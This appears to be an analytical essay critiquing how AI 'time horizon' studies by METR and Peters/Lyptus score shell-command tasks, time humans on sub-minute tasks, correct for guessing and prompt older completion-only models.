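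They report F1 scores, which combine the share of correct answers that a scorer accepts with the share of accepted answers that are correct. A perfect scorer gets 1. With the realistic mistakes, the older method of running the commands and comparing embeddings scored 0.735, compared with 0.90 in Westenfelder and colleagues' easier test. A score of 0.735 is weak, because accepting every answer would score 0.67 if half the answers were correct.

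Jacobs and colleagues raised the score to 0.798 by using a stricter threshold, a better embedding model and a different way of awarding marks. InterCode-Bash and its successor gave a third of the marks for printed output and two thirds for changes to files. On a task that required only printed output, a command that printed the wrong thing but changed no files still got two thirds of the marks. Jacobs and colleagues instead sorted the tasks by whether the command should print something, change files or do both, and scored each kind accordingly.

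They also widened the search for changed files. The older system tracked only certain folders, so a command that listed some files correctly and then deleted the computer's configuration files would have received full marks. Incomplete tracking had made the scoring invalid for 18 of the 300 tasks. Another 12 tasks could not be scored reliably. One of these is to announce system maintenance to everyone logged in, which leaves nothing in the output or the files to compare.

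Neither study tested the best method in the table, in which GPT-4 reads the output, on these harder mistakes, so the 95% accuracy is best read as an upper estimate for real use. Jacobs and colleagues left out language-model judges because using them on all 198,000 attempts in their evaluation would have cost too much.

### Faulty questions in the source data

Accurate scoring does not make up for faulty tasks. Westenfelder and colleagues checked all 224 description-command pairs in InterCode-Bash by hand and found that 113 were faulty or duplicates. Some descriptions asked for something impossible or left out necessary details. Some stored commands did the wrong job or did not run, and some containers lacked a file or program that the task needed. Correcting the set and extending it to 300 descriptions took more than 100 hours.

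The faults that matter for Peters's NL2Bash items are those in the descriptions and stored commands, which affected 84 of the 224 pairs (37.5%). At that rate, about 60 of his 162 items would be faulty. The real number may well be lower, because he could have picked cleaner items and a capable grader can sometimes see that the stored answer is wrong. But he found that some tasks in the existing benchmarks he used were impossible to solve.

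### What scoring errors do to a time horizon

Scoring errors change a model's measured success rate, and so its horizon. Suppose the hypothetical model with a horizon of 8 seconds and a slope of 0.7 is graded by a scorer that accepts only 65% of correct answers, as InterCode-Bash's method did. Its measured horizon falls to about 1.4 seconds, because the measured success rate is 50% where the true rate is 77%. If the scorer accepts 91% of correct answers, the measured horizon is about 6 seconds. A lenient scorer that accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones raises the measured horizon to about 17 seconds.

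The same correction applies to published scores. Westenfelder and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the embedding method, which accepted 83% of correct answers and about 3% of wrong ones in its own accuracy test. GPT-4o scored 74%, and they concluded that translating English to Bash was still difficult for the models of the time. But if those rates held for GPT-4o's commands, its true success rate would be about 89%. The true rate was probably somewhat lower, because GPT-4o's mistakes were probably more realistic than the mismatched answers in that test and so more likely to pass. Even so, the embedding method may have caused much of the apparent difficulty.

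If a scorer makes the same errors for every model and the models' slopes are similar, all the time horizons shift by a similar factor and the growth rate hardly changes. Errors that fall mainly on weak models distort the growth rate more. Small models often surround a command with explanations or formatting, and a scorer that tries to run the whole reply will fail it. Using a program to extract the command, along with a slightly different prompt, raised the score of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, from 12% to 32%, while GPT-4o's score went from 74% to 73%. A time-horizon study that skipped this step would underestimate weak early models and so overestimate the growth since then.

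### When the grader is also being tested

Peters scored both of his shell sets with OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model that judged whether each answer was functionally equivalent to a correct command. He lists errors by this grader among the study's limitations but did not measure how common they were. GPT-4's results when it only read the commands suggest looking first for rejections of correct but unusual commands. GPT-4's 76% accuracy on that task is a poor guide to o4-mini's accuracy, because o4-mini is a later model that reasons before it answers.

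o4-mini was also one of the nine models that Peters tested, and it came first, slightly ahead of the larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters examined the logs, found no obvious grading errors and concluded that noise was the most likely explanation. Each model attempted each task only once. Few tasks were longer than ten minutes, so a handful of lucky passes could change the order at the top.

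If two models each had a 90% chance of passing each of the 362 shell tasks, chance alone could easily produce a difference of eight passes between them. But bias could produce a similar difference. If o4-mini accepted 2 percentage points more of its own correct answers than of another model's, it would gain six or seven passes.

Such a bias could arise even if o4-mini did not recognise its own answers. If it had learned the wrong meaning of a flag, it could misuse the flag in an answer and later approve that answer because of the same mistake. A grader that makes different mistakes would be more likely to catch the error.

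Peters suggests running each model about five times on a larger set of long tasks. This would reduce the noise, but a biased grader would make the same errors in every run, so o4-mini could keep its lead because of those errors. Testing for bias requires results that don't depend on o4-mini's judgement.

The easiest test is to rank the models on the hacking-competition tasks alone, which make up 190 of the study's 552 tasks. A model passes one of these by submitting a secret string of text that it can obtain only by solving the task, so no grader has to judge the answer. If o4-mini still leads on these tasks, its lead does not depend on grader bias.

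Since Peters published his logs, someone could also regrade the saved answers to the shell tasks by having another company's model judge them and running the commands in a sandbox (an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm). If o4-mini had favoured its own answers when grading, it would lose more passes than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro under the new graders. People who don't know which model wrote each answer could then judge a sample. Comparing their verdicts with o4-mini's for each model would show whether o4-mini had been too generous to itself or too strict with the others.

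Noise still seems the more likely explanation. The best models in the study had horizons of about six minutes. Tasks of that length came from the hacking competitions, so o4-mini's grading could affect those horizons only indirectly, through the fit to the shorter tasks. Grader bias is a bigger concern for the early models, whose horizons depend almost entirely on the shell sets.

### Commands that models have already read

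The commands in NL2Bash came from public web pages, and Lin and colleagues put the pairs online in 2018, the year before GPT-2 came out. Every model in Peters's study could have been trained on some of the commands, and the later ones could easily have been trained on the exact pairs. Peters considers this overlap, known as contamination, nearly certain for many of the tasks in his study. He cites research in which contamination raised scores by up to about 14 percentage points on some tasks and made no difference on others.

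CyBashBench was new in 2025, so its questions were probably not in the training data of the models that Peters tested, at least in that form. The training data certainly included the commands, because he chose ones that people use often. This familiarity is not a flaw in itself, since a rating of a few seconds assumes that a person has also used commands like `wc -l` many times. Contamination is a problem when a model reproduces a memorized answer but would fail on a slightly different question.

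Researchers have taken steps to keep test material out of the extra training they do themselves. Lin and colleagues made sure that no command appeared in both their training and test data. Westenfelder and colleagues removed 917 training pairs that matched or closely resembled test questions. These steps cannot remove test material from the web text a model was trained on earlier.

Contamination could be checked directly by rewriting the NL2Bash items with new file names, different numbers and small changes to the job, so that the stored command no longer works. If a model does noticeably worse on the rewritten items, it was probably remembering the old answers rather than using knowledge of the programs. Testing models of different ages would also show whether contamination distorts the trend. If newer models have seen more copies of NL2Bash, their horizons would be inflated more than GPT-2's,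 and growth would look faster than it is.

### Lyptus Research's version of 2026

Peters's study led to a larger one. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the grant for the first study, together with another grant, led to the founding of Lyptus Research, a non-profit AI safety group. By April 2026, when Clark (2026) covered the results in *Import AI 452*, the group had repeated the work with newer models, involved ten security professionals, and added two benchmarks based on vulnerabilities in real software.

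Lyptus used both shell sets but left out some of the tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) gives a total of 291 tasks for the whole study. Peters's two sets had 362 tasks, and the 291 also include tasks from five other benchmarks, so Lyptus must have left out more than 71 of Peters's tasks.

The time ratings changed as well. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the Lyptus study, gives the new ranges.

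| Set | Peters's ratings, 2025 | Lyptus's ratings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |

Dropping the quickest tasks could explain the higher minimums, but not the higher maximums. The longest rating rose from 30 seconds to 5.6 minutes in CyBashBench, a factor of about 11, and by a factor of 4.6 in NL2Bash. Either Lyptus added longer tasks or it gave existing ones longer ratings. New ratings seem more likely, since Lyptus was shrinking the sets and the maximum rose sharply in both.

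Lyptus has published its data, whereas METR has not published SWAA, but the new ratings make both sets less suitable for measuring early models. Some CyBashBench tasks are now rated at a minute or more, and neither set has a task rated below five seconds, while GPT-2's horizon on METR's tasks was about two seconds.

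## Timing people on tasks that take seconds

When METR times contractors on its longer tasks, they work in the same software environment as the models while METR records their screens and voices. Kwa and colleagues report that this set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to each attempt. Ten extra seconds add 0.3% to an hour-long task but make a two-second task take twelve seconds.

The overhead also makes short tasks look closer in length. With ten seconds added to each, a 2-second task and a 15-second task would be recorded as 12 and 25 seconds, so the ratio between them would shrink from 7.5 to about 2. METR could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the overhead can vary between attempts by more than the length of a SWAA task.

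### METR's web app for SWAA

METR built a web app to time people on SWAA tasks. The timer starts after the person has read the general instructions and stops when they choose a response, so it covers only reading the question and answering it.

People could answer each multiple-choice question only once, so that they couldn't click through the options until one worked. On questions with a typed answer, they could keep trying until they got it right or skipped it. There were four timed attempts at each multiple-choice question and three at each typed one, for a total of 249. If these attempts cover only the 66 finished tasks, there were 51 multiple-choice questions and 15 typed ones. If they also cover the five tasks that METR dropped, there were 36 multiple-choice questions and 35 typed ones.

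A task's rating uses only the times of successful attempts. This tends to make ratings too short, because it leaves out people who struggle for a long time and give up. The bias is a concern for METR's longer tasks, where only about half of the attempts succeeded. In SWAA, only 13 of 249 attempts failed, so the bias can hardly change the ratings overall, though losing one timing out of three can still change the rating of a single task.

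Suppose three people answer a typed question in 2, 3 and 9 seconds. The ordinary average is 4.7 seconds, and the geometric mean, which METR uses, is 3.8 seconds (the cube root of 54). The slowest person may have mistyped the answer or looked away for a moment. If that person had taken 18 seconds, the ordinary average would have risen to 7.7 seconds, but the geometric mean to only 4.8.

The median would have been 3 seconds in both cases, but it doesn't reflect how slow the slowest person was. The geometric mean also suits METR's curve, which uses the logarithm of task time, because the logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the three times.

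The web app removes the overhead from SWAA's ratings, but the longer tasks' ratings still include it, so the two sets are slightly inconsistent. If a person spends 20 seconds of a one-minute HCAST task reading instructions and submitting the answer, its rating under SWAA's timing rule would be 40 seconds.

### Estimating times instead of measuring them

Peters had no paid baseliners for *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. A subset of the CyBashBench tasks was done by hand to provide reference times, and he estimated the rest from those. For example, if listing a folder took 1.5 seconds and a two-part pipeline took 9, he might assign 4 seconds to a command that seemed to fall between them.

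The NL2Bash ratings are based less directly on measured times. Peters estimated some reference times, asked the language model Claude Opus 4 to estimate times for a batch of other tasks, reviewed its answers and repeated the process across the set.

*BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human task times from models' results, includes a similar prompt for hacking competitions. The prompt gives a language model a challenge's competition, category and labelled difficulty, along with reference points such as 5 to 10 hours for expert challenges with complex attack chains. It asks for the total time in minutes.

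Using a language model to estimate how long tasks take people, based on reference times, probably works less well for tasks of a few seconds. People often write about how long a hacking challenge took them, but rarely about how long they took to type one command, so the model has little information beyond the reference times. If those are wrong, its estimates will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

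Estimates are also common in better-funded work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, estimates how long an expert would take to do each task in its narrow cyber suite.

Kwa and colleagues compared estimated and measured times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that contractors had sorted into time bands. Four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" band took METR's baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of these times is 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes METR had assigned to that band. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour band took between two and three hours each, close to the assigned two hours.

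Six tasks are a small sample, and the contractors estimated times for an engineer who already knew the code, while METR's baseliners did not know it. Still, an error that mainly affects the easiest tasks can greatly distort measured progress. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, where task times were estimated, and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks. The stronger o1 had horizons of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Because the weaker model looked much worse on SWE-bench Verified, progress looked faster there.

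The equivalent check for CyBashBench would be to time several people on a random sample of the tasks whose times were estimated. That would show how far off the estimates are and whether the error is larger for the quickest tasks.

### Practice and the choice of people

If Peters is right that people are fast at very short tasks because of practice, a task's rating depends on which group of people does it. The same command could be a three-second task for system administrators and a one-minute task for programmers who rarely use a shell.

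Practice affects how long people take to finish a task. In METR's recordings of longer tasks, baseliners (the people being timed) spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one port to another). Someone with the same general skill who did port forwarding every week would have finished sooner.

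On a sub-minute task, a person usually either remembers the answer or has to look it up. Suppose two people type a command from memory in 4 and 5 seconds, and a third spends a minute with the manual. The geometric mean is 10.6 seconds, which isn't close to anyone's time. Averaging works well when people differ in speed, but not when some of them are effectively doing a different task. It would then be more informative to publish the individual times, or to rate the task only for people who know the command.

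Benchmarks also differ in whose times they use. SWAA's times come from METR's staff. CyBashBench's ratings are meant to reflect security professionals, but Peters is a software engineer. For his longer tasks, he used CyBench, a collection of hacking challenges with measured times, but each time comes from the first team to solve the challenge in a competition. These teams were among the fastest in the world, and their members could work in parallel.

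Peters suggests that the fast teams may largely explain why his best models' horizons were only about a tenth as long as those METR found for software. A typical security professional would probably have taken longer on the same challenges, so the same models would have had longer horizons.

People can get faster with practice during a timing session. After ten questions about which team should handle an alert, a person knows what to look for and can answer the eleventh faster. Giving each person the questions in a different random order would stop practice from making particular questions look easier.

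### Reading, thinking and typing

A rating of five seconds combines the time a person spends reading, thinking and entering the answer. *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1980) offers a way to estimate these parts. It predicts how long an expert takes to do a routine job on a computer by adding up the times of small actions. Pressing a key takes about 0.2 seconds for an average skilled typist, pointing with a mouse takes about 1.1 seconds, and pausing to prepare the next action takes about 1.35 seconds.

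Suppose the task is "Make run.sh executable", which means allowing the computer to run the file as a program. The answer is `chmod +x run.sh`, where `chmod` changes a file's permissions and `+x` adds permission to run it. Typing the command takes 16 keystrokes including Enter, or 17 if the Shift key for the plus sign counts.

The model does not cover reading a new question, so the reading times below assume about four words a second. The second column is for a multiple-choice version, where the person sees `chmod ___ run.sh` and picks the flag from `+x`, `-x`, `+r` and `+w`.

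| Part of the task | Typing the whole command | Picking the flag from four options |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.75 seconds | about 1.25 seconds |
| Thinking | 1.35 seconds | 1.35 seconds |
| Pressing keys | 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 seconds | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 seconds |
| Total | 5.3 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

Someone who recognises `+x` immediately might skip the pause and answer in about 1.5 seconds. The multiple-choice version therefore takes about a quarter to a half as long as the typed one, although both test knowledge of the same flag. The typed version is somewhat harder because the person must also remember the name `chmod`, but most of the extra time is spent typing.

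These figures are approximate, as Card, Moran and Newell found their predictions were off by about 21% on individual tasks, or about a second here. The 0.2 seconds per key is for familiar text. For complex codes, they give 0.75 seconds per key, which would bring the same command to about 14 seconds in total. Practice affects the typing as well as the thinking, because an experienced administrator types `chmod` like an ordinary word, while a beginner may have to type it letter by letter.

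The same arithmetic applies to SWAA's shell-script question. "Which file is a shell script?" has six words, and the four options are short file names. Counting each file name as one word, reading all ten words at four words a second takes 2.5 seconds, and pressing a key takes another 0.2. METR rates the task at three seconds, which leaves about 0.3 seconds for thinking.

On a question this easy, the rating mostly measures reading speed. If METR had asked "Which of the following files is most likely to be a shell script?", the seven extra words would have added about 1.75 seconds and raised the rating by more than half. The longer question would have been about equally hard for a person, and probably for a model.

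Reading time also limits how short a task can be, because almost nobody can read and answer even a short question with an obvious answer in much less than a second. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds is close to that limit, so human timing could barely measure a much weaker model, even with easier questions.

### Should typing time count for a model?

It is debatable whether a person's typing time should count, because a language model does not press keys. In the `chmod` example, typing accounts for 60% of the rating. If the file were named "monthly_backup_script.sh" instead of "run.sh", a person typing the full name would need 18 more keystrokes. The rating would rise from 5.3 to 8.9 seconds, although a model would only have to copy a longer name from the question.

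The argument for counting typing time is that a time horizon is supposed to measure human work, which includes typing. The ratings of METR's longer tasks also include typing, so removing it only from the short tasks would make those tasks look shorter relative to the rest.

Typing time is also related to difficulty, at least for weak models. A longer command usually has more parts, and a model that writes text one piece at a time can get any of them wrong. But the relationship is loose, because copying a long file name is easy and a two-character flag may be the hardest part of the command.

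The best solution would be to keep the total time as the rating but also record how long each part of the task takes. A timing app could log when the question appears, when the person first presses a key and when they submit the answer. The time before the first key press would roughly cover reading and thinking. Researchers could then test whether that time predicts models' success better than the total does.

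Such records would also make it easier to compare SWAA with CyBashBench. A person spends nearly all of a five-second SWAA question with four options reading and thinking, but may spend most of a five-second CyBashBench task typing the command. The SWAA question might demand more thought, but the CyBashBench task requires the person to recall the answer rather than recognise it. So it is hard to say which should be harder for a model, even though both are rated at five seconds.

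### How much error the ratings contain

In its 2026 modelling post, METR estimated how noisy the length ratings of its longer tasks were. For measured times, it looked at how much successful attempts at the same task varied in duration. For estimates, it used tasks that a researcher had estimated before anyone completed them under timed conditions. A task's true length is unknown, so METR used the geometric mean of its measured times instead. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of 3 of that mean, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4.

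Averaging the times from several attempts reduces the noise. METR models the error in the logarithm of a single timing as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.78. The standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of timings. With four timings it is 0.39, so 80% of ratings should be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length. With three timings, the factor is about 1.8. When someone estimates the length instead of timing it, the standard deviation is 1.05. A second estimate from the same person or language model may not help much, because it may repeat the same mistake.

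METR assumes in this analysis that SWAA's ratings have no noise. Its reasons are that it timed SWAA differently and that the SWAA tasks have almost no effect on the results it was studying, which were mostly the horizons of recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The assumption is reasonable for those models but not for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons depend on the SWAA ratings.

If SWAA timings varied as much as those of the longer tasks, a task rated at three seconds from four timings would typically have a true length between about 1.8 and 5 seconds. The real range is probably narrower, because the web app removes the overhead and people have nothing to explore. METR has three or four timings for each task, so it could calculate their spread directly instead of assuming it.

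A two-second timing error would make no visible difference on an hour-long task, but it is large on a three-second task, where it would change the rating to one second or five. For the hypothetical model with a horizon of 8 seconds and a slope of 0.7, the predicted success rate is 81% on a one-second task, 67% on a three-second task and 58% on a five-second task. If a three-second task were rated at one second, the model would appear to do badly on an easy task.

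Random timing errors largely cancel out over a whole suite. With 66 tasks and the noise levels above, the average rating would typically be off by only about 5%. However, adding more tasks doesn't correct an error that all the tasks share. If a slow web page added two seconds to every SWAA timing, the tasks at GPT-2's two-second horizon would be rated at four seconds, and its measured horizon would roughly double. Getting the timer's start and stop points right therefore matters more than collecting many more timings.

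### Could shell logs supply real times?

Many people type shell commands every day, and some systems record the times. In *Shell Commands Used by Participants of Hands-on Cybersecurity Training*, Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2021) published 21,459 commands that 275 trainees typed while solving security exercises. Each record includes the command, its arguments, a timestamp and the trainee's working folder. Reusing such logs would cost far less than hiring experts, and the trainees were doing a realistic job rather than answering test questions.

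One timestamp per command is not enough to time a task of a few seconds. Suppose a trainee lists a folder at 10:00:00 and makes a script executable at 10:00:40. The trainee may have read the list of files, gone back to the exercise instructions, considered two other approaches and then typed `chmod +x run.sh` in four seconds, but the log shows only the 40-second gap. The gap also includes the running time of the earlier command, which can be long.

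Taking the shortest gap before each common command would remove some of the waiting, but it would also tend to select times from people who pasted the command or recalled it from the shell's history by pressing an arrow key. Trainees are also still learning, so their times would overstate how long professionals take.

The logs could be more useful for checking Peters's choice of tasks. He judged for himself which commands security professionals use often. Counting the commands in the logs would show how often `chmod` or `grep` comes up in security exercises, though professionals at work may use a different mix.

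Measuring typing time would require a log of individual key presses. The time from the first key to Enter would include corrections, but it would not show when the person began to think about the command, because nobody gave them a question at a known moment. Timing the whole task requires a set question, as in METR's web app.

### How Lyptus's experts rated the short tasks

Lyptus Research advertised for security professionals to help with its 2026 extension of Peters's study. The advertisement, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work contributing "real-world time data" on tasks matched to their skills. Clark reports that the resulting dataset has completion transcripts and time estimates that the professionals calibrated. "Calibrated" suggests that the professionals' results were used to adjust the estimates, but Clark does not say how many of the short shell tasks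 they completed while being timed.

A few seconds of timer overhead could help explain why the minimum rating for CyBashBench is higher in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, but not why the maximum rose from 30 seconds to 5.6 minutes. A rating of several minutes for a single command looks more like the time taken by someone who had to consult the manual or correct mistakes, or like an estimate that allows for this.

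If the experts did take that long, Peters underestimated the time some of his tasks take by a large factor, as the SWE-bench Verified contractors seem to have done with the easiest problems. His rule of choosing only familiar commands would also have failed for those tasks, because experts shouldn't need minutes for commands they use often.

Timing every short task would have cost little compared with the rest of the study. Peters puts payments to the expert participants at about $10,000. By his original ratings, one person would need at most 100 minutes to do all 200 CyBashBench tasks, less time than a single attempt at many of the longer hacking tasks. Three experts could each do the whole set in an afternoon, with breaks, which would give three measured times for every task.

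## Guessing, prompts and models that only continue text

A weak model's score on short tasks can be too high because it guessed some answers correctly, or too low because it learned some answers but replied in a form the scorer can't read. Both errors mainly affect GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models whose horizons depend most on sub-minute tasks.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time. Item response theory has a version for such questions, called the three-parameter model, which adds a guessing rate c to the basic curve:

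p = c + (1 − c) × sigmoid(slope × (log horizon − log task time))

The sigmoid now gives the chance that the model solves the task without guessing. When it has to guess, it passes with probability c, so its success rate never falls below c, however long the task. The horizon in this formula is the task length at which the model solves half the tasks without guessing.

GPT-2 scored 40% on SWAA. If every task had four options, a model could get that score by solving 20% of the tasks and guessing at random on the other 80%, since a quarter of those guesses would be right. Half of its correct answers would then be guesses.

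Correcting for guessing also shortens the horizon. GPT-2's measured horizon is two seconds, the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. With four options, a model scores 50% if it can solve a third of the questions and guesses the rest at random, so its odds of solving a question are 1 to 2. With a slope of 0.7, those odds rise to 1 to 1 at 2 × 0.5^(1/0.7) seconds, which is about 0.7 seconds, or 0.37 of the uncorrected horizon.

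This calculation holds the slope fixed, but guessing affects the slope too. With the corrected horizon, GPT-2 would answer about 7% of 30-second questions without guessing and pass about 30% once guesses are included, while the uncorrected curve predicts 13%. A curve fitted without a guessing rate flattens to fit the extra passes, so the true slope is probably steeper than the fitted one. With a slope of 1.5, the corrected horizon would be about 1.3 seconds.

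SWAA also has questions with typed answers, which are much harder to guess. The average guessing rate is 19% if 51 of 66 tasks are multiple-choice, and 13% if 36 of 71 are, where the 71 includes the tasks METR dropped. The table uses these averages, a slope of 0.7 and equal weight for every task.

| Share of tasks with four options | Answers GPT-2 knew | GPT-2's horizon | Doubling time, 2019–2025 |
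|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 40% | 2 seconds | 207 days |
| 36 of 71 | 31% | 1.3 seconds | 197 days |
| 51 of 66 | 26% | 1.0 seconds | 191 days |
| All | 20% | 0.7 seconds | 184 days |

The last column is a rough estimate. It starts from METR's doubling time of 207 days and fits the extra doublings between GPT-2 and o3 into the same period, without changing any other model.

Kwa and colleagues set c to zero for all tasks. They acknowledge that guessing has a 25% chance of success on some SWAA tasks, but say that ignoring this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and "does not meaningfully affect our results". The claim that only those two horizons are affected looks right. Even if every question had four options, GPT-3.5's score of 95% would still be 93% after correcting for guessing, and stronger models' horizons depend on longer tasks, where guessing rarely works.

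The long-run trend holds, because the corrected doubling times are well inside METR's 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2's own horizon is affected more, falling by between a third and a half in the two middle rows.

The correction also weakens the evidence that progress has sped up. METR's trend for 2023 to 2025, measured without SWAA, has a doubling time of 172 days, 35 days shorter than the doubling time since 2019. The middle rows of the table reduce the difference to between 19 and 25 days, and correcting GPT-3 would probably reduce it further. Kwa and colleagues already considered the 35-day difference to be within the margin of error.

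METR's later *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests a curve that never rises above 99.5%, to allow for careless failures on easy tasks, but it does not test one with a floor for guessing. Its comparison also starts with GPT-4. The post does describe an error in METR's fitting procedure. Until March 2026, the procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which tended to shorten weak models' horizons and would have offset some of the gain from guessing.

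### Guesses that aren't random

The correction assumes that a model picks each option equally often when it guesses. A weak model might instead tend to pick the first option. The right answer comes first in both questions that METR has published, so a model that always picked the first option would get both right. METR may have put the right answers first only in the published versions.

Showing each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, would reveal whether a model favors one position. A model that always picks the first option would pass once, while one that knows the answer would pass all four times. METR's eight attempts per task would allow two rounds of this test.

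Partial knowledge is another complication. A model might have learned that ".txt" and ".md" files hold ordinary text, but not whether ".sh" or ".py" marks a shell script. If it guessed between those two on the shell-script question, it would be right half the time. The three-parameter formula would count that as knowing the answer a third of the time.

Guessing matters less for Peters's shell tasks. Only one of CyBashBench's six formats is multiple choice. If the formats were equally common, a model that could solve none of the tasks would still score about 4% by picking at random. The NL2Bash items are all full translations, so guessing would add almost nothing to a model's score on them.

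### Getting an answer from a completion-only model

A completion-only model continues whatever text it receives. GPT-2 was not trained to answer questions. If it receives a question and four file names, it might add a fifth file name or write another question, because either would be a natural continuation.

Researchers deal with this by putting worked examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. For example, a prompt might begin with three questions about files, each followed by the word "Answer" and the number of the right option. The test question comes fourth, and the text stops just after "Answer". The model is most likely to continue with a number, because a number came next in all three examples. The scoring program reads that number as the model's choice.

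The program also has to ignore anything after the answer. A reply in an OpenAI forum thread, *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?*, warns that such models keep writing because they never learned to signal the end of an answer. The user has to set a maximum length and a stop sequence, a piece of text, such as a line break, that makes the software cut off the output. Otherwise, GPT-2 might give the right number, then invent a fifth question and answer that too. A scorer that looked for the last number would then grade the answer to the invented question.

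The wording of the prompt and the choice of examples can change the score. Trying several prompts and keeping the best score would inflate the result. If GPT-2's true success rate is 40%, chance alone typically moves its score on 66 single attempts by about 6 percentage points. The best of ten equally good prompts would then score about 49% on average, if their results were independent. In practice, the inflation would be smaller, because a model tends to pass the same questions under different prompts. METR avoided this inflation by developing its few-shot prompt on separate tasks.

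Peters wrote few-shot templates for each kind of shell task and used them for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Giving weak models this extra help is reasonable, since the aim is to measure what they can do when they understand the task. But worked examples can reveal answers. If a template shows that `wc -l` counts lines, a model can copy the command into its answer to a similar question. Peters warns that his prompts and templates could have systematically raised or lowered the scores.

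### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Suppose two models each score 40% on four-option questions. The first always replies in the right format, knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest. The second knows 40% of the answers and would score 55% with guessing, but 27% of its replies are unreadable, which lowers its score to 40%. Correcting both scores for guessing alone would give 20% for each, which is right for the first model but half the true figure for the second.

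A format failure can be hard to distinguish from a lack of ability, even when the output is available. Kwa and colleagues print a run in which GPT-3 had to edit a Python script and enclose its commands in tags with angle brackets. It instead wrote lines such as `bash > touch test.txt` and `python > exit()`. These lines name real tools and contain valid commands, so a program with looser format rules could have run them. But the commands only create an empty file, wait ten seconds and quit Python, so GPT-3 would almost certainly have failed anyway.

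SWAA's answers are much simpler, so format problems should be rarer. Researchers could check by counting unreadable replies separately from wrong ones. They could also include control questions that state the answer, such as "The correct option is 3". A model that fails many of these has trouble with the format, regardless of its ability at software tasks.

For multiple-choice questions, the researcher can also skip the reply and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "1", "2", "3" and "4" as the next piece of text, taking the most probable as its choice. This avoids the problem of unreadable replies, but the model can still guess correctly by luck.

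Neither METR nor Peters reports how GPT-2 or GPT-3 scored on the same questions with a different prompt, so the prompt's effect on their horizons is unknown. Even a small effect could matter. Assuming a slope of 0.7, a better prompt that raised GPT-2's success on two-second tasks from 50% to 60% would raise its horizon from two seconds to about 3.6, roughly cancelling the guessing correction.

When METR moved its original tasks from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to a program called Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. METR took the lower scores of GPT-4o and o3 as evidence that both were somewhat sensitive to the set-up, including the prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed, and on the enlarged suite the differences were small for all three models. These later models were trained to follow instructions, so they are a poor guide to how much GPT-2 depends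 on its prompt.

METR tested a version of GPT-3 without instruction training and a version of GPT-3.5 with it. Some of the rise from 65% to 95% on SWAA between the two models may therefore come from giving answers in the right form rather than from knowing more about software.

### Later models in place of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

OpenAI had already withdrawn the original GPT-3 and the first GPT-3.5 models, so METR tested davinci-002 in place of GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in place of GPT-3.5. It plotted the results at the original models' release dates. Kwa and colleagues justify the substitutions by saying that OpenAI advertises the replacements as performing equally well.

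OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, makes a weaker claim. It lists "recommended" replacements, and a company might recommend a new model because it is better than the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, the July 2023 announcement of the change, lists davinci-002 as a new model, so it came three years after the GPT-3 it replaces on METR's graph.

If davinci-002 is better than the original GPT-3, METR's graph shows too much progress between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and too little between GPT-3 and GPT-4. METR could have checked this by running davinci-002 on benchmarks for which the original has published scores. But even if davinci-002's time horizon were twice the original's, GPT-3's point on the graph would be off by only one doubling.

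Peters also used davinci-002, but for GPT-3.5 he used gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model. He dated it March 2022, before it existed. The point labelled GPT-3.5 therefore represents different models in the two studies.

OpenAI set requests for "davinci" to go to davinci-002 automatically from 4 January 2024. Anyone who reran an old script after that date would have tested a different model under the same name, and could easily have missed the change.

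### Zeros for tasks that nobody ran

METR entered zeros for GPT-2 on the longer tasks because GPT-3 had scored zero on them. Removing these zeros barely changed the results, as one would expect from the curve. With a horizon of two seconds and a slope of 0.7, GPT-2 would pass about 8% of one-minute tasks and 0.5% of one-hour tasks, so zeros on most of the longer tasks add little information.

Peters's zeros are more doubtful. He assigned them to both GPT-2 and GPT-3 on all 190 hacking-competition tasks, so he had no GPT-3 runs to support the zeros for GPT-2. He considers this fair, and it probably is for tasks that take hours. But one of the three task sets includes tasks rated as short as 10 seconds, and the hypothetical model with an eight-second horizon and a slope of 0.7 would be expected to pass 46% of 10-second tasks.

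A completion-only model might still fail all of those tasks because they require it to issue commands through agent software. Its scores of zero would then reflect trouble with the format and make its horizon on short security tasks look too low. Refitting the curves without the zeros would show how much they affect the estimate.

### Repeating the measurement after models are withdrawn

GPT-2 is the oldest model in both studies and the easiest to test again, because its weights, the numbers that define the model, are public. Peters downloaded the largest version from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and ran it on his own computer. An outsider could do the same and test it on CyBashBench with different prompts, but could not repeat METR's test, because all but one of the SWAA tasks are private.

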